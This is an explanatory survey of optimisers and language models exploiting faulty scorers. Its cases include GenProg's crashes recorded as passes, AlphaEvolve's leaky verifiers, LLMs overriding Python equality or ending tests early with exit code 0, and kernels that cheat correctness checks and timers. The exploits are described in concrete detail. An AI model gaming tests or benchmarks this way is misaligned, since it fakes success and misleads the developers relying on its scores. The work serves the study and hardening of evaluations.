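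In another experiment, the scorer compared each program's output with a correct answer stored in a file. Lehman and colleagues report that many perfect scores suddenly appeared after several generations, although the programs were plainly broken. One program had deleted the answer files. With nothing to compare against, the scorer gave every program in the population a perfect score. Weimer describes the winning variant as deleting the trusted output and printing nothing itself.

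Neither account includes the code, but ordinary tools can produce this result. Suppose a scorer counts the differing lines that the Unix program `diff` prints when it compares two files. If one file is missing, `diff` sends an error message to a separate channel and prints no differences. The scorer then counts zero lines, as it would for a perfect match, whatever the candidate has printed. This would explain why programs that had deleted nothing also scored perfectly. An empty output would be necessary for a perfect score only if the scorer read the missing file as an empty one.

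As with the aircraft case, the paper that Lehman and colleagues cite for the story does not contain it. Schulte, Forrest and Weimer (2010), in *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code*, describe precautions against dangerous variants. They gave a score of 0 to any program that failed to assemble or link, set a timeout of eight seconds, and ran everything in a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer isolated from the real one. This protects the real computer, but not any answer files stored inside the virtual machine with the candidate. Weimer told the story publicly three years later, so it has a good source even though the citation doesn't support it.

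### A crash recorded as a pass

When a program ends on a Unix system, it returns a number called its exit code. By convention, 0 means success and any other value means an error. A test script normally exits with 0 if none of its tests failed, and the harness records a pass. But a script that stops normally before running any tests also exits with 0, so the harness can record a pass when nothing was tested. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that language models in training had exploited this by ending the test process early with a code of 0.

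The operating system records crashes, which should make them easier to detect, but it stores that record in the same number as the program's exit code. The upper eight bits hold the exit code, and the lower eight show whether a signal, such as the one for an illegal memory access, killed the program. When a programmer extracts the exit code by shifting the number eight bits to the right, the shift discards the lower eight bits and the record of the crash with them.

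| How the program ends | Number from the system | After the shift | Harness that accepts 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit code 0 | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| Exit code 1 | 256 | 1 | Fail |
| Illegal memory access (signal 11) | 11 | 0 | Pass |

GenProg exploited this mistake while repairing the interpreter for the PHP programming language. Weimer described the fix as "always segfault", meaning that the program always crashes with an illegal memory access. He blamed a mismatch in how PHP's test harness and GenProg's wrapper shifted the bits, and asked who would be responsible for such a fault in a company.

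Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, traced the fault to the harness code, which shifted the status by eight bits and accepted the patch if the result was 0. They also found that the harness ran the test script, which was itself written in PHP, on the patched interpreter, so a patch could change how the script behaved. If a bad patch crashed the interpreter, it could crash the test script too, and the harness would record a pass.

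Test scripts that didn't check a program's output also caused false positives. GenProg was run on libtiff, a library for reading and writing image files, where 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended with exit code 0 and ignored the image. GenProg reported 155 patches for libtiff, and Qi and colleagues found that 137 of them gave wrong output on at least one input from the test suite they had passed. Across all the subject programs, the same was true of 304 out of 414 patches. According to Qi and colleagues, the libtiff developers had written their scripts for their own use. A random search needs a test to rule out blank images, which a developer trying to improve the code would rarely introduce.

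These errors greatly inflated the published results. GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects, but Qi and colleagues judged that it had correctly repaired only 2. They then corrected the harness, strengthened the libtiff scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all of them wrong, and after they added tests for those as well, it produced no patches.

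Some of the bad patches were dangerous. One libtiff defect was a faulty check for integer overflow. The test suite included a case in which the check went off when it shouldn't, but no case in which it needed to go off, so GenProg's patches removed the check. This reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code.

Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), the creators of GenProg, accept in their retrospective *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* that tests describe only part of what a program should do, but argue that deleting functions is sometimes acceptable. In one experiment, a repair closed a security hole in a web server's copy of PHP but disabled replacements of single characters in text. They ran 12,000 past PHP requests through the repaired server, and the share of responses that changed was not statistically different from zero. This is a reasonable defence of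 a patch that disables a rarely used function in an emergency, but not of one that the harness accepted only because it misread a crash. Le Goues and colleagues add that tests remain the usual way to judge automatic repairs, including those that language models write.

### Programs that never finish and opponents that crash

Random changes to a program also often create endless loops, so a harness needs a limit to stop them. In one project the scorer limited the processor time a program could use, and Lehman and colleagues report that GenProg then produced programs that slept forever. A sleeping program waits without calculating, so it uses almost no processor time and never reaches the limit. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped it. Neither Lehman and colleagues nor Weimer give the sleeping programs' scores, so it is uncertain whether they passed any tests or only escaped a penalty.

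Other GenProg variants damaged the harness. Weimer mentions programs that killed the process that had started them, and programs that kept requesting memory until it ran out and Linux killed GenProg instead of them. He suggested that anyone who writes tests for automatic repair should ask whether a program that is empty, loops forever or always crashes could pass them. For example, a program that prints nothing passes a test that only checks that the output lacks a certain bad phrase.

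A game-playing program can score by making its opponent fail to respond. For a course at the University of Texas at Austin in 1997, students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row on an infinite board. One student used an evolved neural network that could choose very distant squares because it calculated its moves with an exponential function. Lehman and colleagues report that the network evolved to play such a move immediately. The opposing programs expanded their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the match.

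The memory needed grows very quickly. Suppose an opponent stores a square board with one byte per square. If the network feeds 9 into the exponential function for each coordinate, the move is about 8,100 squares away in both directions. The board then needs about 66 million bytes, as much memory as a good personal computer had at the time. An input of 14 gives a distance of about 1.2 million squares and a board of more than a trillion bytes.

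Lehman and colleagues list this among the exploited software bugs, a label that fits the opponents' code but not the tournament's scoring, which counted wins as the organisers intended. The rule that crashed players forfeit was cautious because it failed closed, giving the worst result to any program that could not show success. But in a two-player game, the worst result for one side is the best for the other, so the rule rewarded the network for causing the crash.

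## Approximation errors in simulators and mathematical checkers

Approximation errors are harder to remove than a bug that counts a crash as a pass, which a programmer can correct after finding it. A simulator calculates a moving body's position at separate moments instead of continuously, and a program that checks a curve tests it at a limited number of points. Both methods leave small errors, which rarely matter for the candidates the programmer expected. But if an error favours certain unusual candidates, an optimiser can keep refining them until the error accounts for most of the score.

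### Energy from the time step

The simplest way to simulate motion is the Euler method, which treats velocity and force as constant during each short time step. Suppose a weight swings on a frictionless spring. Its position is x, its velocity is v, and the spring accelerates it by −ω²x, where ω is the frequency in radians per second. For a time step h, the Euler method calculates:

new x = x + hv

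new v = v − hω²x

The energy per kilogram is ½(v² + ω²x²), and on a real frictionless spring it never changes. But when the new values go into this formula, the terms containing xv cancel and leave:

new energy = old energy × (1 + (hω)²)

Every step therefore adds energy. If hω is 0.1, each step adds 1%, which multiplies the energy by about 2.7 after 100 steps. Fast motion gains far more energy than slow motion, as the table shows for ten simulated seconds with a time step of 0.01 seconds.

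| Time for one full swing | ω | Energy after ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3 seconds | 1 | 1.1 times the original |
| 2.1 seconds | 3 | 2.5 times the original |
| 0.63 seconds | 10 | About 21,000 times the original |

Karl Sims ran into this problem in the early 1990s, when he evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks that turned the joints. Lehman and colleagues report that his simulator first used the Euler method, which worked well for typical motion. But when he tried to evolve swimmers, some creatures twitched small body parts very quickly and swam at unrealistic speeds.

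The formula explains why the parts were small as well as fast. On a spring of the same stiffness, a part with a hundredth of the mass swings ten times as fast, so it gains a hundred times as much energy per step. The creatures were not ideal springs, and the simulated water slowed them, so the formula can't predict how fast they swam.

Halving the time step in the example cuts the gain from 21,000 times to about 150 times, but a creature can cancel the improvement by twitching about 1.4 times as fast. Using the new velocity to calculate the new position works better, because the spring's energy then fluctuates slightly without growing, as long as hω is below 2.

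Sims's walkers also scored highly without walking, but a simulator error was not the cause. He scored them by their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, and they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. A perfect simulator would have given them the same high score, because real towers fall too. Sims had to change the test by letting each body settle before he began to reward movement.

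His jumpers exploited the collision code instead. When a creature knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, an error threw it into the air. In the video game NERO, where robots evolve while people play, the robots evolved a wiggle that let them walk straight up a vertical wall because of a little-known bug in the commercial game engine.

### Soft robots and the length of the time step

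Sims's creatures exploited errors in a simulator whose accuracy the programmer had set. In a later project by Nick Cheney and colleagues, soft robots could also change the simulator's accuracy by evolving a different number of cells. To save computing time, the simulator used the number of cells to estimate how short a time step each robot needed. It gave robots with more cells shorter steps, on the assumption that they were less stable.

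Lehman and colleagues describe how the robots then shrank to only a few cells, which gave them a long time step. Their lowest cells could sink into the ground between steps, before the simulator detected the collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back up to correct the overlap, which supplied free energy, and the robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

Suppose a cell hits the ground at 1 metre per second. With a time step of a thousandth of a second, it can sink up to 1 millimetre before the simulator detects the contact, and with a step of a hundredth of a second, up to 1 centimetre. If the ground acts like a spring, the energy it returns grows with the square of the depth, so the longer step can supply 100 times as much. A real spring would have taken that energy from the falling cell as it was compressed, but the simulated spring is already compressed when the simulator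 first detects the contact.

Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground to absorb some of the push, raised the minimum size of a robot, and adjusted the calculation of the time step to reduce sinking. Raising the minimum size matters most for the scoring problem because it limits how far a robot can lower the accuracy of its own test. Giving every candidate the same short time step would be simpler but would take more computing time.

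Researchers usually fix the fault and carry on, so it is hard to say how often simulators fail in this way. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 anecdotes of all kinds for their 2026 sequel, and 16 of them had not been documented before.

### Formulas outside their range

In William Punch's search for low-energy arrangements of carbon, the physicists hoped to find a new structure resembling the buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon atoms. The algorithm instead put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists' energy model was well tested, but a formula can be accurate for every arrangement that occurs in nature and still give absurd results for others, which probably explains what happened.

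Lehman and colleagues do not name the model, but the Buckingham potential, a standard formula for the energy of two atoms at a distance r, has this weakness:

energy = A × e^(−Br) − C / r⁶

The first term represents repulsion and the second attraction. As r approaches zero, the repulsion levels off at A, while the attraction grows without limit. The table uses A = 80,000, B = 3.6 and C = 570, with distances in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre).

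| Distance | Energy |
|---|---|
| 3.9 | −0.1 |
| 1.0 | 1,600 |
| 0.8 | 2,300 |
| 0.5 | −23,000 |
| 0.1 | −570,000,000 |

The realistic arrangement is the shallow minimum near 3.9. A method that moves the atoms a little at a time from there would not get past the energy barrier at 0.8, so physicists could use such a formula for years without trouble. An evolutionary algorithm can cross the barrier with one large random change, and beyond it the energy falls without limit.

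The physicists patched their model so that atoms could no longer share a point, and the team ran the search again. The new run also found very low energies, this time by breaking a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration. Their first patch had ruled out one bad arrangement, but they still did not know how many others the model allowed.

Games can also have unhandled cases, and in Atari games the optimiser's score is the points it earns. Researchers at the University of Freiburg used an evolutionary algorithm to play *Q\*bert*, in which the player hops around a pyramid of platforms. The algorithm found a sequence of moves that finished the first level without starting the second. The platforms blinked and the player kept gaining points, which raised the best known score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's own counter stops at 99,999 and starts again,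 so the harness must have added up the points separately. If the researchers had read the final score from the screen, the wraparound would have hidden most of the gain.

### Checking a curve at a limited number of points

Mathematical scorers often have to check that a condition holds everywhere, for example that a function is never negative. A computer can't try every number, so a common shortcut is to test the function on a grid of evenly spaced points.

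Suppose a scorer checks a function for negative values at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The function −sin²(100πx) passes because it is zero at all these points, but it is negative everywhere between them and reaches −1 halfway. (In double precision, rounding makes most of the computed values at the grid points slightly negative, by less than 10⁻²⁵, but any ordinary tolerance ignores that.) A grid ten times as fine would catch this function, but −sin²(1000πx) would pass the finer test.

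The grid test becomes reliable if the scorer also uses an upper limit, L, on how steep the function can be. If the points are a distance h apart, the function can drop by at most Lh/2 between them. The slope of −sin²(100πx) reaches about 314, which allows a drop of 1.57 on a grid with a spacing of 0.01. For functions this steep, that grid can't prove that the function is never negative unless the values on it are at least 1.57.

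Georgiev and colleagues, who tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in 2025, call a scorer with such gaps a "leaky verifier" and saw the system exploit several. In most of their experiments, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for a good object within a time limit, such as 100 seconds. One such program can try millions of objects, so it is likely to find even a rare gap in the scorer.

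A few experiments checked a condition only at selected sizes, which can fail in the same way as checking only at points on a grid. For a tiling puzzle from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the researchers asked for a method that worked on a square board of any size, but they scored it only on boards whose side length was a perfect square, such as 36. AlphaEvolve found methods that were optimal for all perfect squares but unreliable for other sizes.

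*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* gives a similar example from algebraic geometry. The aim was to find a formula for a number, or a short list of numbers, that keeps falling as a repeated operation simplifies a singularity, a point where a geometric shape is not smooth. Some early candidates used information that changes with time, such as the number of steps the simulator had taken, so they could fall whatever happened to the shape. After the author closed this loophole, AlphaEvolve found a formula with no failures on 71 test singularities, but a conjecture based on it had a counterexample. He extended the test set to 100 difficult cases and obtained a new formula that passed them all, which is encouraging but not a proof.

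### Wrong areas in AlphaEvolve's scorers

The first problem Georgiev and colleagues attempted concerned the overlap between a function and a shifted copy of itself. The score was the smallest overlap for any shift between 0 and 1, divided by the square of the area under the function. Mathematicians had proved that this ratio can't exceed 0.411, and the best known example reached 0.37. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and in every run it eventually produced a highly irregular one that the numerical integration evaluated incorrectly, resulting in an impossibly high score.

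Suppose a scorer estimates the area under a function between 0 and 1 by averaging its values at multiples of 1/1000. The area under 0.1 + 1.8 sin²(1000πx) is 1, but the function equals 0.1 at each of those points, so the scorer estimates an area of 0.1. If the scorer calculates the overlap correctly and then divides it by the square of this estimate, the score is 100 times too high.

The researchers said that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width. The scorer can add up the areas of these steps directly, so a candidate cannot get a falsely high score from its values between sample points. They had used this restriction on several related problems, where AlphaEvolve improved the known bounds.

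Another error came from joining plotted points with straight lines. The problem was to find the fewest triangles a large graph (a set of nodes with edges between some pairs) can have for a given edge density. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs. The scorer plotted each graph's triangle density against its edge density, joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath. A smaller area scored better.

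The researchers realised their mistake when AlphaEvolve's area became smaller than the area under the true curve, which Razborov had already worked out. That curve bulges upwards between certain points. For example, a graph with an edge density of 1/2 can be triangle-free, and one with an edge density of 2/3 can have a triangle density as low as 2/9. Halfway between, at 7/12, the straight line between those points gives 0.111, but Razborov's formula gives a minimum of 0.119. The scorer was giving credit for graphs that cannot exist, and AlphaEvolve had placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible.

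The repaired scorer drew two lines from each point. The line to the left was horizontal, because deleting edges never creates triangles. The line to the right had a slope of 3, because adding edges creates only a limited number of triangles. The scorer then measured the area below all these lines. With the same two graphs, it gives 0.222 at 7/12, well above the true minimum. This estimate is less accurate than the old one, but its error counts against the candidate. AlphaEvolve could now reduce the area only by supplying better graphs, and it converged on the correct curve.

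In both problems, the researchers knew from a theorem that the scores were impossible. But AlphaEvolve is mainly used on open problems, where the best possible value is unknown and a slightly inflated score would look like a discovery.

### Tolerances in packing problems

Because computers round their results, two circles that should just touch may appear to overlap by a tiny amount. Scorers for packing problems therefore often accept small overlaps, and an optimiser can exploit this tolerance to raise its score.

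One of AlphaEvolve's problems was to fit a given number of circles, for example 26, into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. If a scorer allows two circles to overlap by up to e and a circle to cross the edge of the square by up to e/2, then adding e/2 to every radius in the best valid arrangement gives one that still passes. With 26 circles, this raises the sum by 26 × e/2 = 13e. No accepted arrangement can have a larger sum, because subtracting e/2 from each of its radii would make it valid.

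A tolerance of 0.0001 can therefore add 0.0013 to the result, and a tolerance of 0.000001 can add 0.000013. Whether this matters depends on the size of the claimed improvement. Earlier records for this problem had three decimal places, so Georgiev and colleagues first published a simplified arrangement with truncated values, which was enough for an improvement in the third place. A false gain of 0.001 would require a tolerance of about 0.00008.

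Other researchers then improved the result in its later decimal places, and a short AlphaEvolve run beat theirs. With differences this small, the record could depend on a tolerance of even a millionth, unless everyone shrinks the circles until none overlap. Georgiev and colleagues have published their arrangements at full precision, so others can apply a stricter check.

Some scorers allow any overlap but subtract points for it. This lets the optimiser improve gradually towards valid arrangements, but the penalty can be too weak to prevent small overlaps. The smallest square that can hold five unit squares has sides of about 2.707, with one unit square in each corner and the fifth, tilted by 45 degrees, in the middle.

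Suppose the score is the large square's side length plus the total area of overlap, and lower is better. If the side shrinks by d, each of the four corner squares overlaps the tilted middle square in a small triangle, and the triangles have a total area of 2d². For small d, this penalty is smaller than the reduction in length. The best score is about 2.582, at d = 0.25. Making the penalty 1,000 times as large reduces the best d to 0.00025, but no finite penalty reduces it to zero.

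Georgiev and colleagues used a score of this form to pack copies of a shape into a larger copy. They say they chose the penalty so that no locally best arrangement could contain an overlap, but the five squares show that the area term they print would not guarantee this. Their code may have penalised overlaps more severely than the printed formula does. Their two records for hexagons do not depend on the score alone, because Johann Schellhorn later analysed and refined the packings.

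AlphaEvolve did not exploit every tolerance. In one test, it had to stack blocks so that they reached as far as possible over the edge of a table. The scorer let the upper part of the stack lean slightly too far at each level, but it applied a strict check to the balance of the whole stack on the table. AlphaEvolve's language model worked out the textbook solution, then moved every block back by twice the tolerance to make sure the stack passed the strict check. The result was slightly worse than the true optimum and left the slack between the blocks unused.

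### Scores that are almost zero

In many of these problems, a solution is perfect only if some error is exactly zero, which rounding usually prevents. Mathematicians must then decide how small the error has to be before they can believe that an exact solution exists nearby.

The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions the best known arrangement had 592 spheres, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593. Its total overlap was not exactly zero, but Georgiev and colleagues could prove the record was valid by using a mathematical result to show that any overlap below about 10⁻²⁰ could be removed.

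The researchers were more cautious about spherical designs, which are sets of points on a sphere chosen so that every polynomial up to a certain degree has the same average over the points as over the whole sphere. They accepted any set with an error below 10⁻⁸, and some of these sets improved on published results. But they called the sets solution candidates and left it to future work to prove that exact designs exist nearby.

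### Precautions and their costs

After their early experience, the researchers tried to fix some weaknesses before AlphaEvolve could exploit them. The table lists precautions from five problems and the weakness each one addresses.

| Problem | Possible weakness | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Find a convex polygon in which every corner is equally far from four others | Corners that almost coincide have almost equal distances | Divide the error by the square of the shortest side |
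| Make infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 all touch one another | Nearly parallel cylinders expose numerical inaccuracies | Require all contacts to lie inside a cube with sides of 100 |
| Place points so that no chosen number of them form a convex polygon | Rounding can misjudge points that almost coincide or lie almost on a line | Give minus infinity to such arrangements |
| Make many points lie on many lines | Rounding can count a near miss as a hit | Use whole-number points and lines with rational slopes |
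| Move the largest possible sofa through a three-dimensional corridor | Small geometric errors build up over thousands of cuts | Move in tiny steps and count only volume that provably fits |

These precautions also rule out some valid solutions. For example, some arrangements of points and lines can't exist on a whole-number grid, so AlphaEvolve could never find them. The strict calculation made little difference for the sofa. The researchers estimated a volume of 1.84 but could guarantee only 1.81, which is still larger than the two previous designs, at about 1.74 and 1.77.

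More reliable scorers can also be slower. For one problem about where a function last changes sign, the researchers tried both a fast but exploitable scorer that used floating-point numbers and a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. For some other problems, they kept the fast scorer during the search and checked the results separately, for instance by recalculating areas from many sampled points or retesting polynomials on a finer grid. A separate check can stop a false record from being published, but it can't recover the computing time that AlphaEvolve used to improve invalid candidates.

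The least reliable component was a language model. In a guessing game, AlphaEvolve evolved programs to identify a hidden mathematical function. The programs could pay to see the function's value at a point, or pay ten times as much to question a language model that knew the function. Because each program played about a hundred rounds, the researchers could afford only a very cheap model. They told it never to reveal the function, but some questions made it do so. When a program asked whether the function was periodic, for example, the model might begin its answer by stating the formula. The best programs soon specialised in getting the model to reveal the formula as quickly as possible.

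The researchers then restricted the model to "yes" or "no" and counted any other reply as "yes". This stopped the leak, but the cheap model often answered difficult questions incorrectly. The final programs did better than those without access to a language model, although they were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

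## Faulty reward code and benchmarks for language models

AlphaEvolve's scorers received graphs, coordinates and functions in a form they could check directly. A language model usually answers in text, so its scorer must first find the answer and convert it into a form it can compare. For programming tasks, the scorer also has to run the model's code and sometimes time it. Developers use these scorers to supply training rewards and to produce benchmark results, so one bug can corrupt both.

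### From a written answer to a recorded reward

Suppose a model has to solve contest problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and must put each answer in a box. The scorer passes a reply if any box in it holds the right number. Its programmer expected only one box per reply. A reply with 1,000 boxes, one for each possible answer, passes every time.

After extracting the answer, the scorer parses it, converting the text into a mathematical value so that 0.5 and 1/2 count as equal. Many parsers return Python's empty value, None, when they cannot read the text. If the reference answer uses notation that the parser doesn't support, it also becomes None. Python treats None as equal to None, so the scorer then accepts any reply to that question that the parser cannot read. NaN would have been safer because it does not equal itself.

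The comparison can also fail if the answer is a piece of code. In Python, an object can be defined to equal everything. The blog post *reward hacking* describes a related problem with a benchmark of programming puzzles, in which each model had to write a function whose output made a test return "true". The model gpt-oss-120b did so much better than its strongest rivals that the researchers inspected its answers. They found that it often manipulated Python itself to make the test return "true" without solving the puzzle.

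In programming tasks, the harness can misread an exit code, as GenProg's did, but the tests can also be wrong. Suppose the task is to give any two positive integers that add up to 10, and the test accepts only "3 7". The test then rejects eight of the nine correct ordered pairs. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for measuring reward hacking, contains nine problems whose tests accept only one answer when several are correct. Tests can also contradict the problem statement, for example by requiring a 0 where the statement allows only positive integers.

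The models cheated far more often on these ambiguous problems. A genuine solution is unlikely to pass an arbitrary test, so the surest ways to pass are to hard-code the expected answers or change the test. Rejecting good answers can therefore slow training and, worse, leave cheating as the only behaviour that earns a reward. Flawed tests are also common in well-known benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, after finding flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it audited.

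If the task is to make code faster, the harness also measures time, typically by running the code repeatedly on the same input and averaging the times. Suppose a program needs 100 milliseconds for its calculation, but stores the result and returns it in 0.1 milliseconds on every later run. Over 50 runs, it averages 2.1 milliseconds. Many harnesses discard the first few runs as a warm-up, which lowers the average to 0.1 milliseconds and makes the program appear 1,000 times as fast as it is.

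A strict speed target can remove some cheats. GSO is a benchmark that scores models on how much they speed up software. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that most exploits were too crude to meet a strict target, but that a hack rate of 1–5% remained. When GSO's developers penalised those hacks, OpenAI's o3 fell from second place to sixth and Kimi K2 from fifth to tenth.

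The last step, recording the results, can also inflate a score. Suppose a model solves three problems out of ten, gets three wrong and runs out of time on four. If the harness leaves the unfinished attempts blank and averages the rest, it reports a success rate of 50% instead of 30%. A model that solved one problem and ran out of time on the other nine would score 100%.

### A reward with the wrong sign

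*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI training run in which the reward had the wrong sign. The researchers were training GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a chosen style, such as a positive tone. People picked the best of four continuations, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. Its output, r, estimated how much people would like a continuation.

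A model that maximises r alone drifts into incoherent text that happens to score well. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for moving too far from the original model:

reward = r − β × log(new probability / old probability)

The two probabilities are the ones the trained and original models assign to the continuation, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The original model assigns gibberish an extremely low probability, so a trained model that often writes gibberish receives a large penalty. The average of this logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so researchers call the term the KL penalty.

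While reorganising part of the code, a programmer then introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues write that this would usually have produced incoherent text, but that the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. Their explanation makes sense if the first flip reversed the whole formula, turning the penalty into a bonus for gibberish, and the second flip turned it back into a penalty. The table uses invented numbers to show the difference.

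| Continuation | r | Penalty | Intended reward (r − penalty) | Whole formula reversed (−r + penalty) | Both flips (−r − penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful and fluent | 2 | 1 | **1** | −1 | −3 |
| Sexually explicit and fluent | −3 | 1 | −4 | 4 | **2** |
| Gibberish | −1 | 20 | −21 | **21** | −19 |

The researchers had told raters to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings. Because of the bug, the lowest ratings produced the highest rewards, and the model quickly learned to write only explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. Ziegler and colleagues describe the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

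The KL penalty was meant to keep the text sensible, and it worked just as well on harmful text. This removed the most obvious warning, because gibberish would have made a programmer suspect a bug at once. The researchers suggested letting anyone rating the text halt a run, much as Toyota's Andon cord lets a worker stop the production line. A quick test before training, checking that a good continuation scored higher than a bad one, could also have caught the error.

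### Programs for graphics processors

Kernels are short programs that run on a graphics processor, or GPU, which performs thousands of calculations at once. They carry out most of the arithmetic in a neural network, so a faster kernel can save a lot of computing time. Several groups now use language models to write kernels. A scoring program compares each new kernel's output with that of a slower reference program, allowing for small rounding errors, and then measures the new kernel's speed.

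Combining a correctness check with a speed score is fragile because the fastest kernel is one that does nothing. If a fault in the check lets such a kernel pass, the kernel gets the best possible speed score.

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system for GPUs. The company claimed the kernels ran at 10 to 100 times the speed of PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that the system had cheated the evaluation.

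Sakana AI then apologised and admitted that its system had exploited a memory fault in the scoring code, which let some kernels escape the correctness check. The technology site Hackster quotes the company's statement in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). Sakana AI later introduced a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, which says that existing kernel benchmarks have exploitable loopholes and test too narrow a range of conditions.

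Leftover data in memory can defeat a correctness check. When a program releases a block of memory, the old contents usually stay there until something overwrites them. Suppose the harness runs the reference program, releases the memory that holds its output, and then gives the same block to the new kernel. If the kernel writes nothing, the block still contains the correct answer, so the kernel passes the comparison and takes almost no time to run.

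Wafer, a start-up that tests kernels written by language models, encountered a related fault. A kernel requested more of the GPU's fast shared memory than was available, and an older version of AMD's GPU software failed to report the error. The kernel then read whatever data lay beyond its own memory. This is also called an overflow, but of a memory area rather than a number. The stray data changed between runs, so Wafer ran each kernel again on the same input and rejected it unless every bit of the output matched. This test can also reject legitimate kernels, because some GPU programs add numbers in a slightly different order each time and so round differently. The newer version of AMD's software rejects the excessive memory request.

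### SOL-ExecBench

In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) measured how often kernel-writing agents use such exploits. The NVIDIA benchmark contains 235 kernel problems based on parts of 124 AI models. To get strong solutions for comparison, the researchers ran several language model agents on each problem over multiple rounds, letting later agents build on earlier valid solutions. They rejected 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total, for reward hacking.

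| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate in lower precision and convert the result back | 259 | 6.4% |
| Interfere with the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Do work where the timer does not record it | 100 | 2.5% |
| Return a stored result during the timed runs | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other exploits | 29 | 0.7% |

Automatic checks and a language model reading the code flagged the 14.5%, so the figure includes any false alarms and leaves out any exploits that both missed. It comes from one company's agents working under pressure to produce fast code, so other models or instructions could give a very different rate.

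Some exploits are hard to distinguish from mistakes. One kernel used a feature that records a series of GPU operations and replays them later. The kernel did its calculation while the recording was being set up, which left the right answer in memory for the correctness check. But the recording was empty, so the timed replays did no work. Lin and colleagues call this type of exploit particularly sophisticated, but a human programmer could make the same error by accident and get the same false speed measurement.

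The researchers blocked many of the exploits by changing the harness. It now gives the kernel fresh copies of the input at new memory addresses for each run, tests correctness several times on random inputs, and checks that the timing functions have not changed. It also bans a GPU feature that runs several streams of work side by side, because kernels could use it to hide work from the timer. The ban applies to legitimate kernels too, which the researchers accept because the large calculations in language models seldom benefit from the feature. A person still reviews any solution before it becomes a new baseline, since new exploits occasionally appear.

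*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which also covers GPU kernels, uses a detection method that does not depend on recognising each exploit. The researchers hid some more realistic tasks from the agents. If an agent's score rises on the visible tasks but not on the hidden ones, the agent has probably exploited the scorer. But hidden tasks don't help if they run through the same faulty code, as Feldt's 10,000 extra landings did.

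### Why a tolerance admits lower precision

Kernel scorers need a tolerance because honest programs can disagree. In single precision, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, but 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. A fast kernel often adds numbers in a different order from the reference program, so a scorer that required identical results would reject many good kernels. Scorers usually apply a rule of this form to each number in the output:

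|candidate − reference| ≤ a + b × |reference|

Here a is the absolute tolerance and b is the relative tolerance. The rule checks only the size of an error, not its cause, so it also accepts errors from a kernel deliberately written to use less precise numbers.

Many GPUs multiply 16-bit numbers much faster than 32-bit ones. A kernel can therefore run faster by converting its 32-bit input to 16 bits, doing the calculation, and converting the result back. The output has the required format, but the digits lost in the first conversion are not recovered. The table shows the number 1/3 in three formats. Bfloat16 is a 16-bit format that covers about the same range as single precision with far fewer digits.

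| Format | Bits | Stored value of 1/3 | Error | Tolerance of 0.001 | Tolerance of 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single precision | 32 | 0.33333334 | 0.00000001 | Pass | Pass |
| Half precision | 16 | 0.33325195 | 0.00008 | Pass | Fail |
| Bfloat16 | 16 | 0.33398438 | 0.00065 | Pass | Fail |

Lin and colleagues set their tolerances for 32-bit and bfloat16 problems by running the reference program repeatedly on random inputs, measuring how large an absolute tolerance its results needed, and multiplying that by 1.25. If the results needed 0.000008, for example, the scorer would allow 0.00001. Each problem also has a required share of matching values. If that share were 99%, the remaining 1% of the output could be wrong by any amount.

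Calculating in lower precision can be legitimate, since some problems don't need all 32 bits. SOL-ExecBench permits it if the output has the right format and meets the tight tolerance. When it is an exploit, the objective is usually misspecified, because the comparison works as written but the tolerance is looser than the task requires.

An error that is harmless in the test may also grow on other inputs. The largest finite number in half precision is 65,504, so squaring 300 gives infinity. If a kernel adds up ones in half precision, the total stops at 2,048. A test with only small numbers and short sums would miss both problems, even if it drew new random inputs every time.

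### Times below the physical limit

SOL-ExecBench also calculates the shortest time in which the GPU could do each task. This is either the time it needs for the arithmetic at full speed or the time it needs to move the data, whichever is longer. The researchers call this the speed-of-light limit, and use it in the score:

score = 1 / (1 + (time − limit) / (baseline − limit))

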